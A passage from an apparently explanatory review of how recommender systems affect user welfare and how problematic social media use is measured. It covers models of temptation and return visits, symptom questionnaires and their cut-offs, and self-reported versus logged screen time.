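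A video that is harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.90. Welfare then rises from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions average 12 items, and falls to zero at p = 0.95, where they average nearly 30. Some moreishness is good for this user, so a platform would also be making a mistake if it removed all of it.

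Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. (Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.) If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising their welfare. High use is then a good sign, but nobody can tell from the length of sessions whether a platform meets these conditions.

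A platform could also ask users how much they had wanted to watch. In the third row of the table, they wanted 10 items and watched 19, and the excess of 9 implies that p is 0.9. This excess is the self-control gap, counted in items. It is a poor target because someone who never opens the app has no gap, and in the example where enjoyment rises with moreishness, the user does best with a gap of about two items. Engineers can also learn from design changes. If many people leave as soon as a reminder to take a break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay raises the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

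The model is more optimistic than it looks. In it, users always decide reflectively whether to open the app and can predict fairly accurately what a session will be worth, so nobody keeps returning to an app that makes them worse off on average. Daniel, who has reinstalled the app four times, may be a counterexample. The model also leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest as a topic for later work.

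### Temptation and ratings

One way to find out what users value is to ask them after they have watched something. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two qualities, which can differ from user to user. Enrichment is what the user gets out of the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but with different weights:

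choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The user picks the option with the highest choice score. The key assumption is that f is greater than c, meaning that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is because rating involves more reflection.

Take c = 0.25 and f = 0.75, which are typical values in their simulations. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. A prank video with enrichment 2 and temptation 8 has the same scores the other way round. The user watches the prank and gives the documentary the better rating. With these weights,

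enrichment = (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2,

which correctly gives 8 for the documentary and 2 for the prank. If c and f were equal, the two scores would always be the same and nobody could separate the two qualities. A real platform doesn't know the weights and sees only which items people pick, so it has to estimate everything together from many choices and ratings.

Recommending the most enriching items isn't the answer either, because people may not watch them. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. The same author finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues therefore include an outside option, which is whatever else the user could be doing, and look for the item that maximises

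P(user picks it) × its enrichment + P(user doesn't) × enrichment of the outside option.

The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. It should be tempting enough to compete and reasonably worthwhile if the alternative is online gambling, but if the user would otherwise be revising for an exam, it is best to recommend something dull, such as an informational video about large language models, or nothing. An extra recommendation can therefore hurt the user, whereas under revealed preference the user could simply ignore it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a similar idea to outings, with a system that suggests a trip only if it is likely enough to be worth the time and money it takes.

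Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the platform's items were on average better for users than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people on the platform. In that case engagement was a fairly good guide to what benefited users, as it was for Kleinberg and colleagues when nothing was very moreish.

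They also tested the method on real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data did not record which films people had turned down, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The test therefore shows that the method works if its model of the user is correct, but not that it makes anyone better off.

This picture of the user may well be wrong in places. People might rate a documentary highly because they like to think of themselves as people who watch documentaries, in which case the method would serve their self-image. Anwar and colleagues also note that their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than Instagram or X, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears and hardly choose it. Automatic use is probably most common on such feeds.

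### Return visits

Most people rarely rate what they see, but an app can observe whether each user returns, and researchers have for some time tried to infer value from return visits. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's rate of engagement rises when what they have just seen was useful enough to them, and otherwise falls. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, allows that people may also return on impulse. It assumes that an impulsive pull fades quickly and that the effect of real value lasts.

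In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits. If s is the time since an earlier visit, the rate at any moment is

μ + Σ [a₁d₁·exp(−d₁s) + a₂d₂·exp(−d₂s)],

where the sum runs over all earlier visits and μ is the rate at which the user would turn up anyway. The number a₁ is how many further visits one visit sets off through impulse, on average, and a₂ is how many it sets off because it was valuable. Each depends on how well the content of that visit matched the user's impulsive or considered tastes. The pulls fade at the rates d₁ and d₂, and the central assumption is that d₁ is greater than d₂. (Agarwal and colleagues write these rates as β, which has nothing to do with present bias.)

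The main experiments use d₁ = 4 and d₂ = 1. If time is measured in days, the impulsive pull falls to about 2% of its initial strength after one day, and the pull of value falls to about 37%. If a user came back within the hour after watching arguments but the next day after watching cookery, the method would estimate a higher value for cookery. The platform could then rank items by estimated value and ignore the impulsive part.

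Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two parts can be separated with enough data, provided that they fade at different rates, the user has seen a wide enough variety of content, and what the user sees does not depend on when they visited before. On real feeds, the feedback loop described earlier constantly breaks the last condition.

The method did well on data that the researchers had generated from the model itself. Ranking by estimated value gave the simulated user nearly the greatest possible benefit, while ranking by a mixture of value and impulse gave roughly half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. But the experiment on fading rates used about a million visits by one simulated user, which would take a real person about 140 years at twenty visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help if those people also return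 for the same reasons.

The more serious difficulty is habit. Someone who has opened an app at the bus stop every morning for a year will probably open it tomorrow, whether or not today's visit was any good. A habit can last for months, unlike impulse, which fades quickly in the model. Suppose each visit by one user sets off 0.4 later visits because it was valuable. Each visit by another user sets off 0.1 because it was valuable and 0.3 by strengthening a habit, and both effects fade slowly. The estimate of a₂ would be 0.4 for both users. A platform that ranked by this estimate would give the second user more of whatever strengthens the habit, and would count that as serving their considered interests.

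More data would not let the method separate a slow-fading habit from slow-fading value. In their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the user's tastes very poorly when the two pulls faded at the same rate, as they could in this case. They say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and they accept that people may keep returning when their long-term goals are not being met. They still expect return visits to be a better guide than clicks on average, and cite evidence that value and retention go together. That may be true of most users, but it is least likely to be true of people with problematic use, for whom the method most needs to be accurate.

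Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who do have habits. Each user's estimate of how good an action is combines a habitual part, learned from past rewards, with a goal-directed part that plans ahead:

combined value = b × planned value + (1 − b) × habitual value

In the baseline condition, the recommender optimised only for engagement. Most simulated users who found most of the content addictive settled into a pattern of choosing short-term rewards too often. Users who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform and did better. A researcher who took return visits as a sign of value would have wrongly concluded that the first group was better off.

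Livella and colleagues then added a second module that was rewarded when users stayed away and penalised when sessions ran long. This reduced the addiction-like pattern, although in the first version many users eventually left altogether. When the two modules were trained together, more users alternated between the app and healthier activities. These results come from a small simulation in which the researchers had decided in advance which states were healthy. They show that habit can turn a return visit from a good sign into a bad one, but not how often this happens.

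### When "long-term" means retention

Companies already optimise for return visits in practice. The retention work at Pinterest described earlier is a current case. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as "long-term user value", and the ideal objective they write down is

expected value of Σ γᵗRₜ,

where Rₜ is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set period after the recommendation at time t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and the nearer it is to 1, the more the distant future counts. The horizon can be as long as the engineers like, but what they add up over it is activity.

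Return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the engineers reward earlier behaviour that predicts them. Saving or downloading images later in a session counts in favour of the recommendation that led to it. A "shallow closeup", in which someone opens an image and closes it within about a second without doing anything useful afterwards, counts against it. In a month-long experiment on the home feed, the penalty for shallow closeups raised total time spent by 0.35% and the number of "successful sessions" (those with at least one action such as a save, search or click) by 0.16%. Users also hid and reported fewer images.

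These changes may well have improved the product, since people who open fewer images by mistake and report fewer of them are probably having a slightly better time. Measuring over a longer period also revealed an error in the first version of the penalty. That version improved the overall figures for the home feed, but less committed users were coming back less, so the engineers changed it.

Wang and colleagues measured success by sessions, time spent, active users and rates of action, none of which measures wellbeing. Users could have spent the extra 0.35% of time by choice or automatically. Wang and colleagues call a chain of related images a "rabbit hole" and reward recommendations that lead users into productive ones. Anwar and colleagues mention YouTube users who used the same phrase to complain of being "sucked down" one and of spending a long time watching what they thought was mediocre.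 A company could survey a sample of the users in the experiment to find out which kind of rabbit hole they had entered. Agarwal and colleagues similarly warn that a platform could raise its number of daily active users by making each session so gripping that people keep coming back on impulse alone.

Retention is a better proxy when coming back is a considered decision. If someone has to renew a subscription once a year and is reminded of the price, renewing is evidence of what they think of the service. Opening a free app takes a second and often very little thought, so returning to it is much weaker evidence. In the two-feed example, we can infer from retention that the user will spend another sixty minutes on the feed tomorrow, but not how many of those minutes they will have chosen.

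### Whether the reflective self should decide

All these models give priority to one set of the user's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues do so openly, treating the reflective preferences as the person's "actual" ones and the impulsive preferences as an obstacle. Someone might object that both belong to the same person. Daniel has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it four times, and it isn't obvious why the wish to delete it should count as his actual preference. People's reflective judgements can be snobbish, anxious or borrowed from their parents, while impulsive choices, such as watching a prank video, can bring real enjoyment.

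In the present-bias model, Daniel favours Tuesday's long evening only on Tuesday. He opposes it on Sunday and Monday, and regrets it on Wednesday. A defender could point to this, but the view Daniel holds on most days isn't obviously the right one. Sunday's plans aren't always wise, and Wednesday's hindsight is also biased, because the pleasure is over while the shelves are still on the floor. A better argument is that on Sunday he gives equal weight to pleasure on Tuesday and pain on Wednesday, but on Tuesday he halves the pain merely because it comes a day later. If he can give no reason for halving it other than the date, he seems to be making a mistake by his own standards. This argument works for present bias, but it doesn't show that whatever people say on reflection is right, since they may be reflecting badly or on poor information.

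In the two-feed example, this dispute changes the advice about time limits but not which feed is better. Suppose the −0.1 for an automatic minute leaves out some momentary enjoyment worth 0.15, because the reflective self disapproves of it. Including that enjoyment makes an automatic minute worth +0.05, so feed B gives 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.05 = +6. Feed A is still twice as good, so a platform that cannot tell the two apart is still failing its users. But cutting ten automatic minutes from feed B, previously a gain of 1, is now a loss of 0.5. The important question is therefore whether an automatic minute is worse than what the person would otherwise have done with it.

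### Pleasure, preferences and functioning

Judging whether a minute of automatic use is bad for someone requires an account of what is good for a person, and philosophers have long disagreed about this. On one account, wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The minute is then bad only if it feels unpleasant, leads to something unpleasant or takes the place of something more enjoyable. On another account, wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, so a pleasant minute can still be bad if the person wanted to spend it differently. On a third account, wellbeing consists of functioning well, which includes sleeping enough, learning, working and keeping up friendships. A minute is then bad if it damages any of these, whatever the person feels or wants.

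Anwar and colleagues deliberately let enrichment stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or anything else that users really want to maximise. This keeps the mathematics general, but whoever runs the system has to decide what to ask users. A user may answer "Did you enjoy that?" and "Was that worth your time?" differently about the same prank video, and neither answer would show that they watched it at 1:30 a.m.

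Some researchers combine the accounts. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that what people prefer in the moment is an unreliable guide to what benefits them over time. The paper is about chatbots, which companies often train on users' immediate ratings. It associates wellbeing with functioning well and with judging one's own life to be going well, and divides it into thinking, relationships, emotional state, and identity and agency. Agency includes the sense of being in control, so this definition, like that of Velez and colleagues, makes control part of wellbeing.

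The accounts of wellbeing disagree about which of the invented users is worst off. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, Daniel is worst off, because he keeps doing what he has resolved not to do, while Ines does as she likes. If wellbeing is functioning well, Ines is worst off and Daniel is nearly fine. If wellbeing is pleasure, we would need to know how Ines's evenings compare with her tired mornings, and we don't have that information.

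Ines's stated preferences are also hard to take at face value. She says she enjoys watching until two, but she has spent months with a feed that learned what would keep her up, and her tastes may have changed as a result. If so, a survey of her preferences would partly measure the effects of the feed. A defender of the preference account could ask instead what she would want if she were rested and had spent a few weeks without the app. That is probably a better question, but she can't answer it in her current state, and someone would have to persuade her to take the break.

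## Measuring symptoms with questionnaires

Most studies of problematic use rely on a symptom scale, a short questionnaire about signs of addiction-like use whose answers are added up to give a score. *Assessing problematic use of social media* (Cataldo, Billieux and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 387 papers, of which 107 used the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, 87 used its successor, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, and 36 used the Social Media Disorder Scale. Researchers adapted most of the tools in the review from criteria for addiction to drugs or gambling.

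### How the two main scales work

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has six items, one for each of Griffiths's components. Each item begins "How often during the last year have you", and people answer from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30. The items come from the older Facebook scale, with "social media" in place of "Facebook".

The Social Media Disorder Scale has nine items, which its developers adapted from the DSM-5's proposed criteria for gaming disorder. People answer yes or no about the past year and get one point for each yes. Shortened a little, the items of the two scales are:

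| Subject | Bergen scale | Social Media Disorder Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | thought a lot about social media or planned how to use it | could think of nothing but the next chance to use it |
| Tolerance | felt an urge to use it more and more | felt dissatisfied because of wanting more time on it |
| Mood modification | used it to forget personal problems | used it to escape negative feelings |
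| Relapse | tried to cut down without success | tried to spend less time on it but failed |
| Withdrawal | became restless or troubled if prohibited from using it | felt bad when unable to use it |
| Conflict | used it so much that work or studies suffered | had serious conflict with parents or siblings over it |
| Other consequences | (none) | neglected hobbies or sport; argued with others over it; lied about time spent on it |

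The Bergen scale has only one item for each condition in the working definition. The relapse item measures control, and the conflict item measures harm. Someone who gives the lowest answer to both items and the highest answer to the other four would score 22, which is above several commonly used cut-offs. On the Social Media Disorder Scale, an adolescent can reach the usual cut-off of six points without reporting any neglected hobbies, arguments or family conflict.

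Daniel would score 5 on the Bergen relapse item but 1 on conflict, because his work is fine. Ines would score 5 on conflict but 1 on relapse, because she has never tried to cut down. Each would need 12 more points from the other four items to reach 18. On both scales, a low relapse score can mean that someone cut down easily or, like Ines, never tried.

Answers to the family items depend partly on the family's rules. A fourteen-year-old whose parents allow half an hour a day might truthfully report serious conflict, arguments, lying about time spent online and feeling bad when unable to go online. Those answers would add four points to the score, and the half-hour limit could be their main cause.

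### Core and peripheral criteria

Suppose Omar scores 5 on salience and tolerance and 2 on the other four Bergen items. He thinks about social media constantly and wants more of it, but he rarely uses it to forget his problems, fails to cut down, gets restless without it or lets his work suffer. Beth scores 1 on salience and tolerance and 4 on the rest. She seldom thinks about social media when she is away from it, yet she often tries and fails to cut down, and her work suffers. Their totals are

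Omar: 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 18

Beth: 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18.

Omar's points come mainly from the peripheral criteria and Beth's from the core criteria. On the core items alone, Omar has 8 points out of 20 and Beth has 16. A researcher who has only the totals would treat them the same.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues tested whether this distinction shows up in real answers. They gave both scales to 2,761 adolescents at schools in Valencia and Madrid, along with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction and self-esteem. They then compared a statistical model in which one underlying quantity produces all the answers with models with two, one core and one peripheral. The best model had salience and tolerance as peripheral and everything else as core. They counted mood modification as core because its items cover only escape from bad feelings and leave out the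 "buzz" in Griffiths's definition.

The two-part model improved the fit more for the Bergen scale than for the Social Media Disorder Scale. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better and the researchers counted anything below 0.06 as excellent, the Bergen scale went from 0.077 with a one-part model to 0.041 with a two-part model, which is good evidence that its items measure two things. The Social Media Disorder Scale went only from 0.082 to 0.077, so the two-part model fits it slightly better, but neither model fits it especially well.

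The two groups of criteria also had opposite links with distress. Higher core scores went with more depression, anxiety and loneliness and with lower life satisfaction and self-esteem, while higher peripheral scores went with less distress and higher satisfaction and self-esteem. It would be easy to conclude that thinking about social media all day is good for teenagers, but the model included both groups of criteria at once, so the peripheral result compares adolescents with similar core scores. To see the difference, suppose that

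distress = 3 × core − 1 × peripheral.

The two scores often rise together, and if both rise by one point, predicted distress rises by 2. In a simple comparison, adolescents with high salience and tolerance would therefore be more distressed than others, even though higher salience and tolerance predict less distress among adolescents with the same core score. The finding is a good reason not to add the two scores into one total, but it doesn't show that preoccupation is harmless.

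Other researchers have divided the items differently. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues cite an analysis of the Social Media Disorder Scale that grouped relapse and withdrawal with heavy involvement, and found no difference in how the two groups of items related to wellbeing. Their own peripheral group has only two items, which is few for a reliable measure, and they replaced the original answer formats with six levels of agreement. I would be surprised if salience were as good a sign of trouble as conflict, but it is still unclear where the line between them falls.

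### Which symptoms distinguish patients from regular users

Researchers can also judge the items by checking which ones pick out people with a clinical diagnosis. *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 81 patients aged 12 to 19 from two Chinese hospitals with 81 regular social media users and 81 controls who did not use social media regularly. A psychiatrist interviewed the participants and their families, and checked the phone's screen-time record when their accounts of time spent disagreed. The diagnosis followed the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder, applied to social media.

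This table shows the share of patients and of regular users who met each criterion. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of all 243 participants that the criterion alone would classify correctly.

| Criterion | Patients | Regular users | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impairment | 100% | 15% | 93% |
| Withdrawal | 91% | 17% | 91% |
| Giving up other activities | 93% | 16% | 91% |
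| Escape | 85% | 17% | 88% |
| Loss of control | 100% | 27% | 87% |
| Tolerance | 90% | 33% | 84% |
| Preoccupation | 93% | 40% | 81% |
| Deception | 70% | 32% | 78% |

Functional impairment performed best, but the diagnosis required both it and loss of control, so the 100% figures were guaranteed. Giving up other activities also overlaps heavily with the ICD-11's "increasing priority". Withdrawal is the more interesting result because it performed very well without being part of the diagnosis. Critics who think withdrawal makes little sense without a drug have to explain why these patients reported it five times as often as regular users.

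Preoccupation and tolerance did worse, mainly because many healthy users have them too. This fits the Spanish results fairly well, though both criteria still carried some information. Deception did worst, and Xie and colleagues suspect it depends too much on family and culture.

The comparison was also easy. The patients used social media for at least 40 hours a week, and a psychiatrist rated all of them at least moderately ill. The study included nobody like Daniel, whose case is hard to classify, and excluded anyone with depression or another psychiatric disorder. The criteria would probably do less well in an ordinary clinic.

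### How cut-offs drive prevalence

To say how many people have a problem, researchers have to turn scores into a yes or a no. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* notes that the Bergen scale has no universally validated cut-off, and research teams use at least five rules. Some require a total of 18, 19 or 24. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* describes two others: a lenient rule requiring a score of 3 or more on at least four of the six items, and a strict rule requiring it on all six.

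Suppose Carl gives the middle answer, 3, to everything, so that he also totals 18. The rules classify the three people as follows:

| Rule | Omar | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 18 or more | problematic | problematic | problematic |
| Total of 19 or more | not | not | not |
| Total of 24 or more | not | not | not |
| 3 or more on at least four items | not | problematic | problematic |
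| 3 or more on all six items | not | not | problematic |

The lenient rule separates Omar from Beth, but only because Beth's high answers are spread over more items. It would also pick out someone who scored 3 on salience, tolerance, mood modification and withdrawal and 1 on relapse and conflict. More oddly, the strict rule picks out Carl, whose answers are all middling, but would miss Beth even if she scored 5 on all four core items, because her score for thinking about social media is too low.

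The choice of cut-off score can greatly change how many people a questionnaire classes as problematic users. In *Social media problematic use, memory concerns, and confidence in young female students*, 14% of 456 students had problematic use with a cut-off of 24, and 42% with a cut-off of 19. Students above the cut-off had lower grades than the rest whichever score was used, so the link with grades doesn't help to choose between the two cut-offs.

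The higher cut-off is better supported because an earlier study by Xie's team compared it with clinical diagnosis. In the team's 2026 sample, patients averaged 27.5 on the Bergen scale and regular users averaged 19.5. A cut-off of 18 or 19 would therefore classify the average regular user, who has no diagnosis, as a problematic user.

Even a fairly accurate rule produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. The DSM-5 rule for gaming requires at least five of nine criteria, and 79 of the 81 patients met it, as did 13 of the 81 regular users. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils who use social media regularly, and 50 of them have the disorder. At those rates, about 49 of the 50 would meet the rule, along with about 152 of the other 950. About three-quarters of the pupils who met it would not have the disorder.

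The best-known international figures come from the Health Behaviour in School-aged Children (HBSC) survey, which researchers carry out every four years with the World Health Organization's European office. In *A focus on adolescent social media use and gaming*, Boniel-Nissim, Marino and colleagues (2024) report that 11% of adolescents aged 11, 13 and 15 had problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. Rates ranged from 5% in the Netherlands to 22% in Romania. The 11% for social media and the 12% at risk of problematic gaming are based on different standards, because the survey used a cut-off of six on the Social Media Disorder Scale and five on its nine-item gaming scale.

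The cut-off stayed the same, so it can't explain the rise since 2018. The pandemic might explain some of it, since the later survey overlapped with lockdowns and online schooling. Adolescents may also have become more inclined to describe their use in these terms.

Pooling studies doesn't remove the problem. Xie and colleagues give a range of 3.5% to 25% for worldwide prevalence, citing their own earlier work and a meta-analysis of 32 nations by Cecilia Cheng and others. If two teams had scored the same 456 students, each using one of the two cut-offs, a pooled estimate would be 28%, which is wrong by either standard. A pooled figure is useful only if the studies used the same rule or the analysis reports each rule separately.

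### Addiction to offline friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues made the same point with a parody, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They reworded items from several social media scales, including the Bergen Facebook scale, replacing social media with "spending time with friends". The resulting questionnaire had 37 items, such as becoming irritable when unable to see friends, and 807 people rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale.

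The new scale passed the usual checks. Scores were stable over four weeks, and people who spent more time with friends scored higher. Satchell and colleagues then applied the lenient rule, which required an answer of "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on at least 19 items. This rule classed 558 people, or 69%, as addicted to their friends. The strict rule, which required such an answer on every item, classed only five people as addicted.

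Twenty of the 37 items concerned thinking about friends, wanting to see them and using their company to avoid boredom. A person could therefore pass the lenient threshold without reporting that friends had disrupted anything. Respondents scored much lower on the items about disruption (an average of 2.4 out of 5) than on those about thinking of friends and wanting to see them (3.3).

The study shows that stable scores and plausible correlations are not enough to validate a scale, because a scale for a made-up disorder can have both. It doesn't show that social media addiction is imaginary, since a test can be bad even when the disorder it is meant to detect is real.

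### People who feel addicted

Far more people describe themselves as addicted than symptom scales identify as at risk. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports on two studies by Anderson and Wood, covering 1,204 US adults in total. In the first, of 380 Instagram users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction.

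Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The participants' average age was 44, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30. Esther Rincón, another psychologist, says in the same article that clinicians do see very serious cases, but that patients rarely come in because of Instagram itself and usually have another condition.

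If the symptom scale correctly identifies who is addicted, then users overestimate their addiction. But many people probably call themselves addicted when they mean that they can't stick to their own limits. Daniel would very likely say he was addicted, though a scale might well not classify him as addicted. Some of the 18% may have trouble controlling their use without being addicted.

In the second study, the experiment mentioned earlier, Anderson and Wood divided 824 users into two groups and had one group reflect on their addiction to Instagram before both answered questions about control and blame. The group that reflected felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The experiment measured feelings straight after the exercise, so it doesn't show that the addiction label changes how much people use Instagram.

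Researchers who want to measure control in a survey should probably do so before presenting a symptom scale. The scale is a series of questions about addiction, and people may feel less in control after answering them.

Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media spread the label "social media addiction". In three years of US coverage, they found 4,383 articles with that phrase and 50 with "social media habit". The count shows which phrase journalists prefer, but not whether readers learned it from them.

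### The case for the scales

The scales have faults, but their six or nine questions take only a couple of minutes and need no clinician, so a survey can include them alongside questions on sleep, school and friends. Scores are also fairly stable over time. *Social media addiction*, a paper on attachment and personality, cites a study in which young adults took the Bergen scale twice, three months apart, and their two scores agreed closely.

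Because so many researchers use the same items, they can compare countries and years. Gracia, Fernandez-Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic social media use and adolescent wellbeing*, analysed HBSC answers from 331,240 adolescents in 43 countries. In every country, adolescents with higher scores on the Social Media Disorder Scale reported more psychological complaints and rated their lives lower. Each extra yes went with a life rating about 0.19 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. If every yes counts equally, an adolescent with six would rate their life about 1.1 points lower than one with none. The analysis allowed for how often adolescents used social media, so frequency of use alone does not explain these associations.

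The survey measured everything at the same time, so low mood could be raising the scores rather than problematic use lowering mood. One item covers using social media to escape negative feelings. Only people who have negative feelings can do this, so unhappy adolescents would score higher on the item even if social media harmed no one. In data from 33,586 adolescents in ten countries, *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* found that escape was both the most common symptom and the one that most clearly connected problematic use with loneliness. Dropping the escape item would show how much of the relationship with distress remains without it.

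### What the scales leave out

The items in both scales refer to "social media", which in the Spanish study included WhatsApp as well as TikTok and YouTube, and none is about a recommender system. A high score could come from a teenager who can't stop watching recommended videos or from one who can't stop checking a group chat, where no algorithm chooses the messages. Cataldo and colleagues found that researchers had adapted the Bergen scale for Twitter, YouTube and the Chinese network QQ by changing the name in each item. The adapted items identify the platform but don't separate its feed from its other functions.

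Another gap in the HBSC survey is that it sorts adolescents without problematic use into "non-active", "active" and "intense" users by how often they are in contact with other people online. If Ines watches videos alone until two in the morning and messages nobody, she counts as a non-active user unless she reports at least six symptoms.

Some symptoms may not be specific to social media. In the ten-country data, conflict, deception and problems with others were strongly related across gaming and social media. The researchers suggest that these symptoms reflect a general condition rather than the use of one medium. For example, an adolescent who argues with their parents about games probably argues with them about TikTok too.

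Researchers could still use a symptom scale to help test a recommender by giving different feeds to different groups and comparing their scores afterwards. But the usual items cover the past year. After a four-week trial, accurate answers would describe eleven months with the old feed and one with the new, so researchers would need to shorten the period the items cover.

### Building a better instrument

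Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues recommend scales that follow the ICD-11, such as the Assessment of Criteria for Specific Internet-use Disorders (ACSID-11). The ACSID-11 has three items each on impaired control, increasing priority, and continued or escalating use, and two on impairment in daily life and marked distress, according to *Validation of the Thai Assessment of Criteria for Specific Internet-use Disorders (ACSID-11)*. One control item is about whether people "had trouble keeping track of when you started the activity". People answer separately for each activity they do, such as gaming, shopping or using social networks. *Validation of the english assessment of criteria for specific internet-use disorders (ACSID-11)* found that the expected structure held among 1,823 users of Tinder and online pornography, which is some evidence that the format works for different activities.

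The ACSID-11 suits the working definition much better than the older scales because it has separate items for control and harm. Daniel would probably score high on the control items and low on the impairment items, and Ines would probably show the reverse, but a combined score would hide this difference. The ACSID-11 also still treats social networks as one activity and covers a whole year.

A sound questionnaire for recommender systems would keep this separation. If it included salience and tolerance, it would report them as signs of involvement. It would record whether a person had tried to cut down before recording whether they had failed. It would have separate items on harm to sleep, study, work and relationships, and for adolescents a parent's account or school records could supplement the answers. Researchers would set the cut-off score by comparing questionnaire results with clinical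 interviews that included borderline cases.

A useful questionnaire would name the app and distinguish the recommended feed from messages and posts by friends. Items might include "In the past four weeks, how often did you keep watching recommended videos after you had decided to stop?" and "Have you tried turning off autoplay, and what happened?" The answers would show where the trouble arises and suggest what to test, but they couldn't show how much the ranking contributes. Measuring that would require comparing feeds.

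## Measuring use, and whether high use alone is evidence of harm

The main symptom scales rely on people's own judgements of how well they control their use, which are hard for anyone else to check. The amount of use should be easier to measure, because phones and platforms record it automatically, but most studies have relied on people's estimates from memory, which are often badly wrong.

### Four ways to measure use

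The easiest way to find out how much someone uses an app is to ask them. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, participants estimated their average daily time on social media across all their devices. Research assistants then helped them take screenshots of the iPhone's Screen Time page, which shows the logged totals for the past seven days. A device log covers every app on the phone, but it leaves out computer use and doesn't record what was on the screen.

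Platform logs are the records on a company's own servers. They cover all of a user's devices and show what the person did inside the app, such as which posts they saw and which notifications they opened. Outside researchers can rarely get them. They also cover only one platform, so if someone leaves TikTok for YouTube at midnight, TikTok's logs show only that they stopped using TikTok.

In data donation, users download their own records from a platform, as EU data protection law entitles them to do, and pass them to researchers. The file may list each video and when the user watched it, so researchers can study what people watched without the company's cooperation. But people willing to hand over their viewing history are probably not typical, and the company largely decides how much detail the file contains.

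### The accuracy of people's estimates

Someone who opened an app forty times yesterday, often while doing something else, can't remember every visit, so they guess how much they used it. Across 44 studies with about 52,000 participants, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*. This means that reports account for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

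Group averages were not much more accurate. The average estimate fell within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. Of the other 46 average estimates, half were too high and half were too low. In the most extreme case, people reported an average of 73 minutes when the logged average was 4. Because the errors go both ways, researchers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed percentage.

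Scores on scales of problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. This isn't necessarily a fault in the scales, because measures of problematic use and high use shouldn't match closely if the two are different things.

Newer studies differ considerably in how closely self-reported use matches logged use. *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, a review of survey formats, cites a correlation between the two of 0.38 in one study and 0.04 in another. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the estimates of 495 US adolescents with records from a tracking app on their phones. The app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use a day. Their estimates averaged 1.63 hours straight after the tracking period, but 1.44 hours for the past year.

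Average self-reported use can match average logged use even when individual reports are far off. If one person guesses an hour too high and another an hour too low, their average is still right. People also misremember which apps they use. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 289 participants said they used Facebook, but only 206 spent any time on it while the researchers were logging their phone use.

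Random errors in people's estimates of their use make a real relationship between use and symptoms look weaker. If the true correlation between actual use and symptoms is 0.30, and people's estimates correlate 0.38 with their actual use, a survey would show a correlation of about 0.30 × 0.38 = 0.11, provided the errors are random.

If mood affects how people misreport their use, a survey can show a link between use and unhappiness where there is none. Suppose two teenagers each spend two hours a day on an app. One is content and reports two hours. The other is miserable, feels she is wasting her life on her phone and reports four. A survey of many such teenagers would appear to show that heavier users are unhappier, even though they all use the app equally.

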